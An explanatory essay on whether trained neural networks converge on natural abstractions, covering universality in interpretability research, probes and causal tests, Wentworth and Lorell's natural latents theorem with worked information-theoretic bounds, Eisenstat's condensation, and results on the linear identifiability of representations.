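# Natural abstractions in trained neural networks, and how architecture affects them

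## What is a natural abstraction, and what would it mean to find one in a neural network?

An abstraction is a summary of part of the world that keeps the information relevant to other parts and drops the rest. For example, the temperature and pressure of the air in a tyre summarise that air without recording where each molecule is. A driver doesn't need the positions, because no single molecule has a predictable effect on the ride. An abstraction is natural if a wide range of learners would come to use it because of how the world is structured. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, is that such abstractions exist and that human brains and artificial neural networks are among the learners that will come to use them.

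Neural networks are convenient for testing this because researchers can train dozens of them, vary one factor at a time and record every internal value. Researchers can't do any of these things with brains.

### Two networks and a great many dogs

Suppose two laboratories each train a neural network to sort photographs into categories, and many of the photographs contain dogs. Each network takes in a photograph as a list of pixel values. The first layer consists of simple units called neurons, each of which multiplies those values by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the results and passes the sum to the next layer. Later layers do the same, and the last one gives a score for each category. The number a neuron produces for a given photograph is its activation. The activations of one layer together form a vector, and the vectors a layer produces for a set of photographs are the network's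 representation of them at that layer. Two pictures of spaniels may have almost no pixels in common and still lie close together in the representation at a late layer.

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, usually as a direction in its activations. A direction is a weighted mix of neurons. The further a photograph's activations lie along the "dog" direction, the more strongly the network represents a dog. Sometimes a single neuron encodes a feature, but neurons can also respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no obvious connection. In the same network, one layer has a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. A direction can still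 represent such a feature because it can combine many neurons. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that high-level concepts have repeatedly been observed to behave like linear directions across deep networks, although only approximately.

The laboratories also choose an architecture, an objective, an optimiser and a seed before training starts. The architecture is the network's fixed wiring. For example, a convolutional network slides small pattern detectors across the image, while a transformer cuts the image into patches and mixes information between all of them. The objective is the score that training pushes up or down, such as how much probability the network gives to the correct label (or, in a language model, to the next word). The optimiser is the rule that turns errors on a batch of examples into small changes to the weights. The seed is the random number that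 sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

If the two laboratories use the same setup except for the random seed, their networks will have different weights but very likely about the same accuracy. Do both networks contain the abstraction *dog*, and would they still if one laboratory had used a transformer?

### Wentworth's three claims

Wentworth split the hypothesis into three parts, and it pays to keep them apart because the evidence for them is so uneven.

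Wentworth called the first claim abstractability, meaning that for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. A turning gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but the far end of the gearbox responds almost only to the gear's angle of rotation, because noise in between washes out nearly everything else. He points out in a set of lecture slides that something like this has to be true fairly often for science to work as it does, since scientists predict systems with vast numbers of variables by controlling a handful.

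The second part, human-compatibility, is the claim that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language, such as the concepts of trees, pencils and apples. Critics dispute how widely this holds, since a concept like justice may depend a good deal on human instincts and history. The third part, convergence, is the claim that a wide variety of learners end up with approximately the same summaries.

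The first two parts are empirical. One can simulate a physical system, compute how large a summary its distant surroundings call for, and then see whether that summary is something people have a word for. Convergence is partly mathematical. What Wentworth wanted was a set of theorems saying which learners will acquire which abstractions in which environments, with experiments on trained systems to show which theorems are worth trying to prove. (His later work on natural latents, variables that satisfy two exact conditions, is an attempt at such theorems.)

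The hypothesis claims that learners converge on similar internal variables. If two networks gave identical answers to every question but reached them through quite different internal variables, that would count against it. The hypothesis allows for learners that lack some abstractions. Someone who has always lived on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. Wentworth's claim is that there is no continuum of slightly different snow concepts, so anyone who acquires one acquires more or less the same one. He takes the speed at which people learn new words as a sign of this, because a few examples would never be enough if the candidate meanings formed a continuum.

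Convergence could hold without human-compatibility if every network converged on a summary that no human has ever thought of.

### The universality claim

The idea that separate networks learn the same things is older than Wentworth's hypothesis. Its best-known statement came out a year earlier, when Olah and his co-authors, who were studying image networks neuron by neuron, made three claims that they labelled speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small sub-networks that carry out a recognisable computation. The third, which they called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

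Olah and colleagues described their own evidence for it as "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors, and a less obvious kind of unit called a high-low frequency detector, in four well-known image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. But the four named networks are all convolutional, and both kinds of detector belong to early vision, where one would most expect different networks to have features in common. Olah and colleagues left open whether such features were typical.

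They also warned that highly correlated neurons in different networks can detect different features. Earlier studies had taken such correlations as a sign of shared features. A detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's whole body will fire on many of the same photographs, so their activations will be highly correlated. To tell them apart, a researcher needs photographs that contain one feature without the other, such as a fur coat on a hanger and a hairless dog.

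Olah's group stated universality as a claim about networks, without much explanation of why it should hold. Wentworth's hypothesis attributes convergence to the structure of the world and extends the claim to people. Finding the same curve detector in different networks is therefore weak evidence of convergence, and almost no evidence about whether networks share people's higher-level concepts, such as dogs or friendship.

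The evidence has grown a great deal since 2020. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects reports of similar representations across seeds, widths, architectures and objectives, and even between vision and language models, but notes that the similarity between networks and brains remains controversial. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis strengthens the claim, proposing that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a weaker version, comparing networks to sharks and dolphins, which have similar bodies because they faced similar pressures. On this view, the similarity between networks may be real and useful but still disappear when the architecture or training changes.

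### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and people intend things in terms of their own concepts. Someone who asks a system not to hurt the dog is talking about the dog, not about pixels or molecules. If the system's internal variables include something close to *dog* and *hurt*, researchers can hope to locate those variables, check whether they respond in the right circumstances, and refer to them when specifying what the system should do. *Convergence of abstractions* describes a more ambitious version of this idea. Given a world model with a good enough representation of human values, one could build a comparatively simple optimiser around it that "points" to that representation as its target. The same page calls this far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence.

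Shared concepts are far from sufficient for alignment. A network can represent what people want very accurately while the system pursues something else, and the hypothesis covers only which concepts a learner has, not its goals. *An Ontology of Representations* goes further, arguing that convergence wouldn't make alignment any more tractable, partly because current systems may be converging on the world as human instruments and theories have already filtered it. Still, researchers can't begin the locating and checking without shared concepts.

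In the bad case, a network may predict well using features that nobody can translate into human terms. Medical imaging provides a small example. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) concerns features that help a classifier because they correlate with the correct diagnosis or organ label. A tiny change to the image can make these features indicate a different label. When researchers isolate them as pictures, people generally see something like noise.

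Shared features and circuits would also save researchers work, because what they learned from one network would carry over to the next. Olah and colleagues imagined that the best case would be a kind of periodic table of visual features. In the worst case, researchers would have to pick a few models that matter to society and hope that companies stop replacing them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the downside just as bluntly. It discusses an apparent counterexample, in which small networks had seemed to learn unrelated circuits for a single task, but argues that the architectures it studies share one class of solution after all.

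### Five tests

"The network has learned the concept *dog*" can mean several things, and papers that report success often use only one of these meanings. A natural abstraction in the full sense would have to pass five tests.

1. The concept recurs across seeds. Retrain the same architecture on the same data from a different random start, and the concept turns up again.
2. It recurs across architectures, so that a convolutional network and a transformer both end up with it.
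3. Researchers can extract it: some procedure picks it out of the activations, and does so reliably.
4. It does causal work in the network, which is to say that altering it alters the output in the way one would expect from the concept.
5. It matches a human concept, on the hairless dogs as well as the spaniels.

Even the first of these requires a decision about what counts as the same concept. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), working with a toy transformer and a small public language model called Pythia-70m, argues that two seeds learn the same features only up to a rotation. Turn one network's activation space by the right amount and the feature directions line up; compare them without turning and they disagree. A researcher who skipped the rotation would report a failure that isn't there. (The opposite mistake is to allow so flexible a translation that any two networks would match.)

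A concept that passes one test may fail another. Researchers have best documented this for concepts that can be extracted from a network but play no causal role in it. The usual tool for extraction is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a label such as "contains a dog". The probe has to be simple or the test becomes trivial, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains, because a powerful enough probe could learn to recognise dogs from little more than the pixels. On language models, even a simple probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers run a control with random labels, according to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that the later layers may never use what the probe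 reads. To test whether they do, researchers can remove the direction that the probe found and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a version of that experiment on the language model Llama-3.2-1B. For each of four concepts, the study separated the internal features that fed only the probe from those that fed only the model's output. Deleting the probe-only features changed the model's top prediction in 0% of cases, while deleting the output-only features changed it in 100% and left the probe's score almost unchanged. Sorting the features by what they fed makes some of this contrast likely, and for one concept, truthfulness, the probe was barely better than guessing. But the two groups were of broadly similar size, so the probe used many features that had no bearing on the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds the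 same split, but also a smaller set of features that drive both the probe and the behaviour. Those are better candidates for a concept that the network uses.

A part of a network can affect its output without recurring when the network is retrained. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style language models in 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for most of them and 5 for the largest. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each word's vector draws on the words before it. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of the retrained copies. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to perfect in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. They then deleted heads one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. In the later layers, the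 heads that recurred least tended to be the ones whose deletion harmed predictions most. The correlations are small and noisy, so this is a tendency at best, but it is enough to rule out the assumption that whatever matters to a network will also appear in its retrained copies. Changing the optimiser to a variant that also shrinks the weights during training made the heads in the deeper models noticeably more stable but barely changed performance, so good performance alone doesn't indicate how much of a network's interior would survive retraining.

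What networks of one architecture have in common may not extend to other architectures. Adversarial examples are images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that these examples transfer well between networks of one architectural family but poorly from convolutional networks to vision transformers.

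That leaves the human test. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. They recur in all four networks that Olah's group compared. Nobody had the concept before researchers found these detectors, but people can understand it once someone explains it.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often the dimensions that recur across networks also mean something to people. Mahner, Lam and colleagues ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 image networks of varied architecture, objective and training data, and broke down each network's pattern of similarities among the photographs into 50 dimensions. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other networks, and showed people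 the photographs that ranked highest on about a thousand of the dimensions. Raters could find no common thread in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. So recurrence and human meaning are strongly related, with exceptions in both directions, at least for everyday objects and for networks that people built for their own purposes. Recurrence had almost nothing to do with how much a dimension contributed to its network's similarity structure (the typical correlation within a network was 0.08). The dimensions peculiar to one network, which mostly meant nothing to the raters, therefore account for as much of that structure as the shared ones do.

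## When must two learners with the same predictions share a concept?

Two learners can make identical predictions with quite different internal variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised this problem for scientific theories. Two theories may fit all the same observations even if their unobservable parts have nothing in common. So identical outputs alone are no reason to expect two networks to share a concept.

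*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes a kind of variable and proves that learners in a broad class must all have it, at least implicitly, if they make the same predictions. It also proves that no other kind of variable comes with this guarantee.

### The theorem

Alice and Bob are ideal Bayesian agents, meaning that they assign probabilities to everything and update them correctly. Each has a model of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and the two models give the same probability to every combination of values. Each model also explains X₁ and X₂ using latent variables ("latents"), which are quantities the agent doesn't observe, and Alice's latents may look nothing like Bob's.

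Suppose a sealed container of gas has settled to a single temperature, and let X₁ and X₂ be the exact molecular states of two chunks of it, some distance apart. Either state alone is enough to estimate the temperature very accurately, because each chunk contains so many molecules. Wentworth and Lorell call this property redundancy. Someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about X₁ from X₂, a property called mediation. A natural latent is a variable that has both properties.

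Many variables meet only one of the two conditions. Either chunk is enough to determine whether the gas is hotter than 20°C, but that fact doesn't mediate, because a precise temperature reading from one chunk would still improve one's guess about the other. The temperature together with the position of a particular molecule in X₁ does mediate, but X₂ contains no information about that position.

Suppose that one of Alice's latents, L′, satisfies redundancy. This means that L′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Suppose also that Bob's latent, L, satisfies mediation. Given any value of L, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and equal quantities can be independent only if they are constant, since otherwise learning one would tell you the other. So for each value of L there is only one possible value of L′, which makes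 L′ a function of L, even though Bob may never have thought about L′.

If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, the argument applies in both directions, so each is a function of the other. It also follows that a natural latent is the smallest mediator (every other mediator contains it) and the largest redundant variable.

Alice can get this guarantee only from a natural latent. Her latent must already mediate, because the setup requires both agents to explain any connection between X₁ and X₂. The guarantee also requires her latent to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. Bob could use X₁ itself, which mediates because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Her latent therefore satisfies the redundancy condition as well as mediation, which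 makes it natural.

### Allowing for error

Hardly anything in the world satisfies these conditions exactly, so the theorem would be of little use if small errors made it fail. We measure the errors with information theory. The entropy H(A) is the average number of bits needed to write down the value of A; a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. H(A | B) is the average number of bits still needed by someone who knows B, and the mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits that knowing one variable saves in describing the other.

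The redundancy errors are e_red1 = H(L′ | X₁) and e_red2 = H(L′ | X₂). The mediation error is e_med = I(X₁; X₂ | L), the information that X₁ and X₂ still share when L is known. We want to bound H(L′ | L), which is how far L falls short of determining L′. Start by splitting it according to what X₁ adds:

H(L′ | L) = I(L′; X₁ | L) + H(L′ | L, X₁)

The last term is at most e_red1, because knowing L as well as X₁ can't increase the uncertainty about L′. In the other term, replacing L′ with the pair (L′, X₂) can only increase the information about X₁, and the chain rule for information splits the result in two:

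I(L′; X₁ | L) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | L) + I(L′; X₁ | L, X₂)

Here the first piece is e_med. The second is at most H(L′ | X₂), or e_red2, since X₁ can't supply more information about L′ than was missing. Adding everything up gives the bound:

H(L′ | L) ≤ e_med + e_red1 + e_red2

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to a coin. Carol initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median result, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, L is the bias, and L′ is the median of the first batch.

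The batches are independent given the bias, so e_med is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so e_red1 is zero as well. The second batch nearly always has the same median, except when the coin is close to fair, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines the median to within 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's main figure is about 0.12 bits because they use the larger redundancy error twice; they leave the sharper bound as an exercise. (Direct calculation puts the true value of H(L′ | L) at about 0.04 bits, so neither bound is far off.)

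The example uses the median because the bias isn't strictly redundant. A batch of 1,000 flips is enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, but neither batch is enough to determine the later decimal places. A looser kind of natural latent, called stochastic, allows this imprecision because it requires only that one batch add little to what can be learned about the latent from the other. The conjecture is that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a strictly redundant one exists too. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports failed attempts at a proof, although numerical searches support the conjecture.

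### When there is no natural latent

Suppose someone flips a fair coin and sends out many copies of the result, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Let X₁ and X₂ be two of the copies. The original result mediates between them exactly, but a single copy leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the original, out of an initial 1 bit. The two redundancy errors add up to 0.94 bits, so Alice can conclude almost nothing from the bound about whether Bob's latent contains the original result.

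Now let X₁ be a block of 100 copies and X₂ another block of 100. A majority vote within either block is practically never wrong, so the redundancy errors almost vanish and the original result becomes a natural latent. Only the way of dividing the world into parts has changed. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping for another reason. Their error bound gets worse as the number of parts increases, so for 1,000 rolls of a die, they suggest comparing the first 500 with the last 500.

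With single copies, two quantities from information theory determine whether any variable can do better than the original result. Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. It is at most the mutual information I(X₁; X₂), because such a variable can't contain more information than X₁ and X₂ share. Wyner common information is the least information about X₁ and X₂ that a mediator can contain. It is at least I(X₁; X₂), because a mediator must account for everything they share. An exact natural latent is both redundant and a mediator, so it can exist only if all three quantities are equal.

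For two single copies, the numbers are 0, 0.32 and 0.74 bits. The first is zero because every combination of values is possible. If X₁ = 0 can occur with either value of X₂, and so can X₁ = 1, then any function that always has the same value on both parts must be constant. The same is true of any two variables with no impossible combinations. If they are independent, the natural latent is a trivial constant. Otherwise, they have no exact natural latent.

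Strictly speaking, this also rules out the blocks of 100, since 100 errors in a row are possible. Gács–Körner common information drops to zero with the slightest noise, so practical cases need the version of the theorem with error terms.

Most everyday concepts are redundant but don't mediate. If a photograph shows a dog's head on the left and its tail on the right, either half is enough to recognise a dog. But the halves also share coat colour and lighting, which *dog* doesn't account for, so *dog* isn't a natural latent between them. It is still a function of any mediator, because that part of the theorem needs only redundancy. The natural latent, if there is one, contains everything that each half reveals about the other.

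### From ideal agents to trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell proved their theorem for agents with probabilistic models of X₁ and X₂. The image classifiers in the two laboratories lack such models, because they give probabilities for labels, which don't determine how likely the right half of a photograph is given the left half. The theorem fits language models better, because multiplying the probabilities they give to successive words yields a probability for a whole text.

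Even so, two language models never make exactly the same predictions, and approximate agreement isn't enough to guarantee a shared concept. Suppose Alice thinks that two computer files, each a million random bits long, are unrelated. Bob agrees but allows a 1-in-1,000 chance that the second is a copy of the first. If Alice is right, Bob's forecasts are worse than hers by only about 0.0014 bits per pair of files. But Bob needs a latent for the contents that the files may share. This latent mediates exactly and has redundancy errors of about 0.01 bits, so it is very nearly natural. Nothing in Alice's model corresponds to it, even though it contains about 1,000 bits on average (a million in the rare case of a copy).

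*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* examines this weakness. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls it the main remaining loophole, but points out that the two agents could in principle resolve their difference by experiment, since they predict different things. Alice and Bob, for example, could inspect a few thousand pairs of files. Trained networks don't ordinarily get to run experiments until they agree, and their predictions probably differ most in rare cases. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, one author confirms that the result isn't robust to approximate agreement, and mentions a version based on algorithmic information as a partial workaround.

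The agents also have to agree on how to divide the data. Critics of Wentworth's programme made this point in 2023, when he was still using earlier definitions, but their example also applies to natural latents. In it, two particles on a line are always either both to the left of zero or both to the right, so the position of either particle reveals the side. But a physicist might instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance vector from one particle to the other. Only the centre of mass then reveals the side, so that information is no longer redundant.

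Wentworth replied that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into variables. Nobody's senses measure variables that combine the states of five distant patches of space. The critics weren't fully persuaded, partly because many small local changes of description can add up to a global one. The locality argument seems reasonable for networks trained on pixels, since neighbouring pixels come from neighbouring places. It is less clear what the natural parts of a text are.

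Suppose X₁ is the first half of a text and X₂ is the second half. A language model's predictions about the second half depend on the first half only through the activations the model keeps after reading it. Taken together, those activations therefore mediate between X₁ and X₂ under the model's own probabilities. If either half alone would show that a story is about a dog, the theorem applies, and the activations determine that it's about a dog.

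This result supports the natural abstraction hypothesis less than it seems to. The theorem guarantees that a mediator contains the information, but not that the network represents it as a direction in its activations or as a variable that it uses for anything. The words of the first half are also a mediator, for the same reason that Bob could use X₁ as his latent, and nobody would say that a list of words has the concept *dog*.

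The same critics also made a sharper version of this objection. Some functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse, and cryptography depends on them. If such a function is reversible in principle, a message scrambled with it keeps all its information, but nobody can recover it in practice. By the standards of information theory, a network that stored its concepts this way would share them with us perfectly. Wentworth fully agreed that his results left out how a learner encodes its abstractions, and said that this had become his main line of work. The 2025 theorem still leaves it out, because Alice's latent is a function of Bob's but that function may be too hard to compute in practice.

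Information theory doesn't separate one concept from another, either. Any patch of a turning gear reveals both the gear's speed and its temperature, so it also reveals their product and the speed squared times the temperature. A learner that tracks those two mixtures has the same natural latent as one that tracks speed and temperature, because a natural latent is unique only up to relabelling. The theorem therefore doesn't support Wentworth's claim that there is no continuum of slightly different snow concepts.

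Why might a network develop natural latents in a usable form and not just keep the raw data? Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition. A system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to keep only what it needs, and the natural latent is the smallest variable that will do. A system that has to cope with the loss of any one input will tend to track what the other inputs also reveal. If that's right, architecture should matter. A recurrent network has to squeeze everything it has read into a state of fixed size, whereas a standard transformer keeps activations for every earlier word, so the recurrent network has more reason to discard the rest. But none of this is part of the theorem, which concerns agents that already have their models and is silent about learning. (Identifiability results, which deal with whether a model's predictions determine its internal variables,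 come closer to that question.)

Some of the 2023 criticism no longer applies. Critics objected that the theorems of the time described only what survives at infinite distance, where even the speed of a gear no longer matters. The 2025 theorem holds for finite systems and has explicit error terms. Critics also objected to Wentworth's claim to have basically proved that the summaries relevant far away are small. He conceded that he had been overexcited, and the 2025 theorem does not limit how large a natural latent can be.

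The guarantee also may not cover every human concept. A commenter on *Natural Latents* pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't come close to determining, and the author accepted this. Whether a dog is in pain may be one example. If neither half of the evidence is enough to tell, the redundancy condition fails and the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Condensation

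The theorem treats everything that X₁ and X₂ share as a single lump. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) tries to divide that lump into concepts by tracking which parts of the data each piece of information is about.

*Elementary Condensation* illustrates the theory with three words. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each word is then one of two options from that topic, such as *cat* or *dog*. This makes four bits of information: one for the topic and one for each of the three words. The information is stored in files so that someone can look up any subset of the words, but they must read every file that concerns any word in that subset.

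If we file each word separately, each file needs two bits, so answering a question about two words means reading four. But two words contain only three bits between them, because they share the topic. If we instead file the topic once, tagged as being about all three words, the same question means reading one bit for the topic and one for each word, which is the minimum of three. If we tag the topic as being about only the second and third words, the file for the first word has to repeat it, and a question about the first word and one of the others again means reading four bits. A perfect condensation is a filing system that lets us answer every possible question by reading the minimum number of bits.

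Suppose two agents have each perfectly condensed the same data, and each collects everything in its files tagged with a given set of words or with any larger set that includes it. Eisenstat proved that each agent's collection is a function of the other's, whichever set of words is chosen. So agents who organise the data well enough must have corresponding concepts at every level, not just one undivided body of shared information.

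*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* shows that a natural latent gives a simple condensation, with the latent in one file about all the parts and the leftover details in a separate file for each part. This conversion at most doubles the error. Conversely, a good condensation yields a weak natural latent for any subset of the data, meaning one that can be worked out from the parts even when any one of them is left out. The agreement of two natural latents is then a special case of Eisenstat's result.

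Perfect condensation requires that any single observation be enough to work out every latent that bears on it. Eisenstat's follow-up, *Research Directions in Condensation*, relaxes this by letting the latents be worked out from several observations. In one example, each observation is the sum of rolls of two biased dice from a larger collection, and the latents are the biases. You can't learn much about either die from one sum, but you can from many sums together. If the groups of observations that different latents bear on are distinct enough, the latents of two good condensations should match one to one.

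Otherwise the agreement is looser. Eisenstat considers a random walk, a path that moves up or down at random at each step. One agent might describe the path by its height at the midpoint, then at the midpoints of the two halves, and so on, while another might divide it at different places. No variable in one description has an exact counterpart in the other, but a few variables from one are enough to work out each variable in the other. This is an awkward halfway case for a hypothesis about shared concepts, because the agents understand the path equally well and could translate between their descriptions, but not one variable at a time. Eisenstat also sees reasons to think that the colours at different points of a visual scene won't allow near-perfect condensation, partly because features such as a tree and its branches are too close in scale to separate cleanly. That would be a serious restriction,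 since most of the evidence on universality started with visual scenes.

### Tests on real networks

The critics' most practical complaint in 2023 was that there had been no major empirical test almost two years after Wentworth announced the project, even though he had developed the theory in order to test the hypothesis. Meanwhile, people who studied networks directly were already making progress on universality. Wentworth answered that he had run fairly simple checks the previous summer, on networks trained to read handwritten digits, using an earlier definition of abstraction. He said that he ran experiments to find out what he needed to know, not to build a defensible case. For the details he was still unsure of, it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing.

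That's a fair description of early-stage research, but it gives outsiders little information. Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of natural latents in a trained network since then. *Elementary Condensation* comes closest, applying the filing cost to features from language models, including GPT-2 small.

The procedure takes the model's activations at the last word of each of 50,000 short stretches of text and breaks them down into features by one of three methods. The first is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The second is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The third uses random directions as a control. The procedure then turns each feature into a yes-or-no concept, tags it with the word positions it correlates with, and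 measures how many bits the concepts save compared with recording every word separately.

On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible saving, and the other methods achieved much less. It also did better than the other methods on the openings of children's stories, but by a smaller margin. Its top feature on the stories responded to "once upon a time there was a", which is information about all eight words at once.

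Principal component analysis clearly did best on a task where the model had to notice that the first word of a list had appeared again. The two positions in that task share a choice among 50 possible words, but the sparse autoencoder used each of its few concepts for a single word. On random passages from the web, every method came within about 0.1 bits of treating the words separately. *Elementary Condensation* attributes this to the choice of parts, since word positions in a random passage have no consistent roles. The critics' concern about how to divide the data therefore applies in practice.

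These results show that the filing cost can rank ways of breaking down activations, and that the ranking depends on the form of the shared information. They aren't evidence that two learners agree. *Elementary Condensation* says it didn't test the agreement theorem, and suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different seeds to see whether their best concepts match.

A direct test of natural latents would measure the three errors in the bound. One could take two language models with different architectures and similar predictions, and split a large number of texts into halves. For a candidate concept, such as whether the story involves a dog, one could train one predictor on the first halves alone and another on the second halves alone. Their average loss on new texts, in bits, gives an upper estimate of the redundancy errors. The mediation error is the number of bits that the text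 of the first half still saves in predicting the second once we know the network's internal state. This error is zero by construction for the full set of activations, but it need not be zero for a single layer at a single position, where a researcher would want to find the concept.

If the three errors totaled 0.1 bits, that layer would have to determine the concept to within 0.1 bits in both models. A simple probe could still fail to find the concept, because the translation might be hard to compute. A more informative experiment would compare many concepts to see whether simple probes find a concept in both models more often when its redundancy errors are small. The theorem doesn't require that pattern, but its absence would cast serious doubt on the natural abstraction hypothesis.

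## Does training fix what a network represents?

The natural latent theorem does not restrict the form of the shared information, because Alice's latent can be any function of Bob's, however hard to compute. Identifiability results can be much stricter. A model is identifiable if its predictions determine its internal variables up to a stated class of changes, and the result is stricter when that class is smaller. If two networks with the same predictions can differ only by a rotation, they arrange their inputs in the same pattern, rotated. If any reversible function can relate them, they are only guaranteed to contain the same information.

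### Data alone can't pick out the axes

Suppose two independent causes generate dog photographs. One, z₁, sets the size of the dog, and the other, z₂, sets the brightness of the light. Each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A learner sees only the photographs and tries to recover the causes.

Let u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which rotates the axes by 45°. Each new variable is again Gaussian with variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, this means they are independent. A model that draws u₁ and u₂ at random, rotates them back to z₁ and z₂ and renders the photograph therefore produces exactly the same distribution of photographs as the true process. So we can't tell from any amount of data that the real causes are size and brightness rather than combinations such as "size plus brightness".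 The same argument holds for a rotation by any other angle.

Gaussians are an easy case because two of them together look the same from every direction. If the causes are uniform and the data are a linear mixture of them, independent component analysis can find the axes. But photographs aren't linear mixtures, and a nonlinear scrambling can make uniform causes as ambiguous as Gaussian ones by converting each variable into a Gaussian, rotating, and converting back. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that infinitely many such scramblings exist for any independent causes with a probability density, and that in each one every new variable depends on all the old ones.

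Locatello and colleagues concluded that a learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, that suits the data. They then trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of images with known causes, using six methods meant to supply such a preference and 50 seeds per setting. On average, the choice of method accounted for 37% of the variation in how cleanly a network separated the causes. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%, and the seed for the rest. They also found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without knowing the true causes. All these networks had the same convolutional architecture, so the representations failed to recur across seeds, which is the first and easiest of the five tests.

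### Equal predictions and the last layer

The scrambling works because a flexible decoder can undo it. Most classifiers and language models have no such flexibility at the end, where they turn their last hidden layer into probabilities by a simple formula:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here x is the input, such as a photograph or the text so far, and y is a possible output, such as a category or the next word. The last hidden layer is f(x), a vector of M numbers, and g(y) is the vector of learned weights for output y. The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. Dividing by the sum over all possible outputs makes the probabilities add up to 1.

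Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models make the same predictions and their outputs are varied enough, then f₁(x) = A f₂(x) for some invertible matrix A, which is the same for every input. The proof is short. Pick two outputs, a and b, and take the ratio of their probabilities. The denominators cancel, and since the ratio is the same in both models, taking logarithms gives

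(g₁(a) − g₁(b))·f₁(x) = (g₂(a) − g₂(b))·f₂(x)

Doing this for M pairs of outputs and stacking the differences as rows gives two square matrices, D₁ and D₂, with D₁f₁(x) = D₂f₂(x). If both matrices are invertible, f₁(x) = D₁⁻¹D₂f₂(x), so A = D₁⁻¹D₂.

This is a much better guarantee than the one for natural latents. Suppose a linear probe detects dogs in the first network by computing w·f₁(x). That equals w·Af₂(x), or (Aᵀw)·f₂(x), so the linear probe Aᵀw gives exactly the same readings in the second network. The critics' worry about cryptographic scrambling doesn't arise at this layer, because linear maps are easy to compute.

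The matrix A can still stretch and shear as well as rotate, so the theorem doesn't fix which neurons encode the dog or the angle between the "dog" and "cat" directions. It also doesn't fix which photographs lie close together, so two photographs of spaniels could be nearest neighbours in one network but not in the other.

The assumption that there are M independent differences requires a model to have at least M + 1 outputs. Language models easily have enough. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers in its last layer and about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Image classifiers often have too few. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, has 2,048 numbers in its last hidden layer and usually chooses among 1,000 categories. That gives at most 999 independent differences, so at least 1,049 dimensions of the layer could vary without affecting any prediction.

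Both networks also need last layers of the same width. If the widths differ and each network uses its full width, they can't make exactly the same predictions. The predictions must also match exactly, which they never do in practice.

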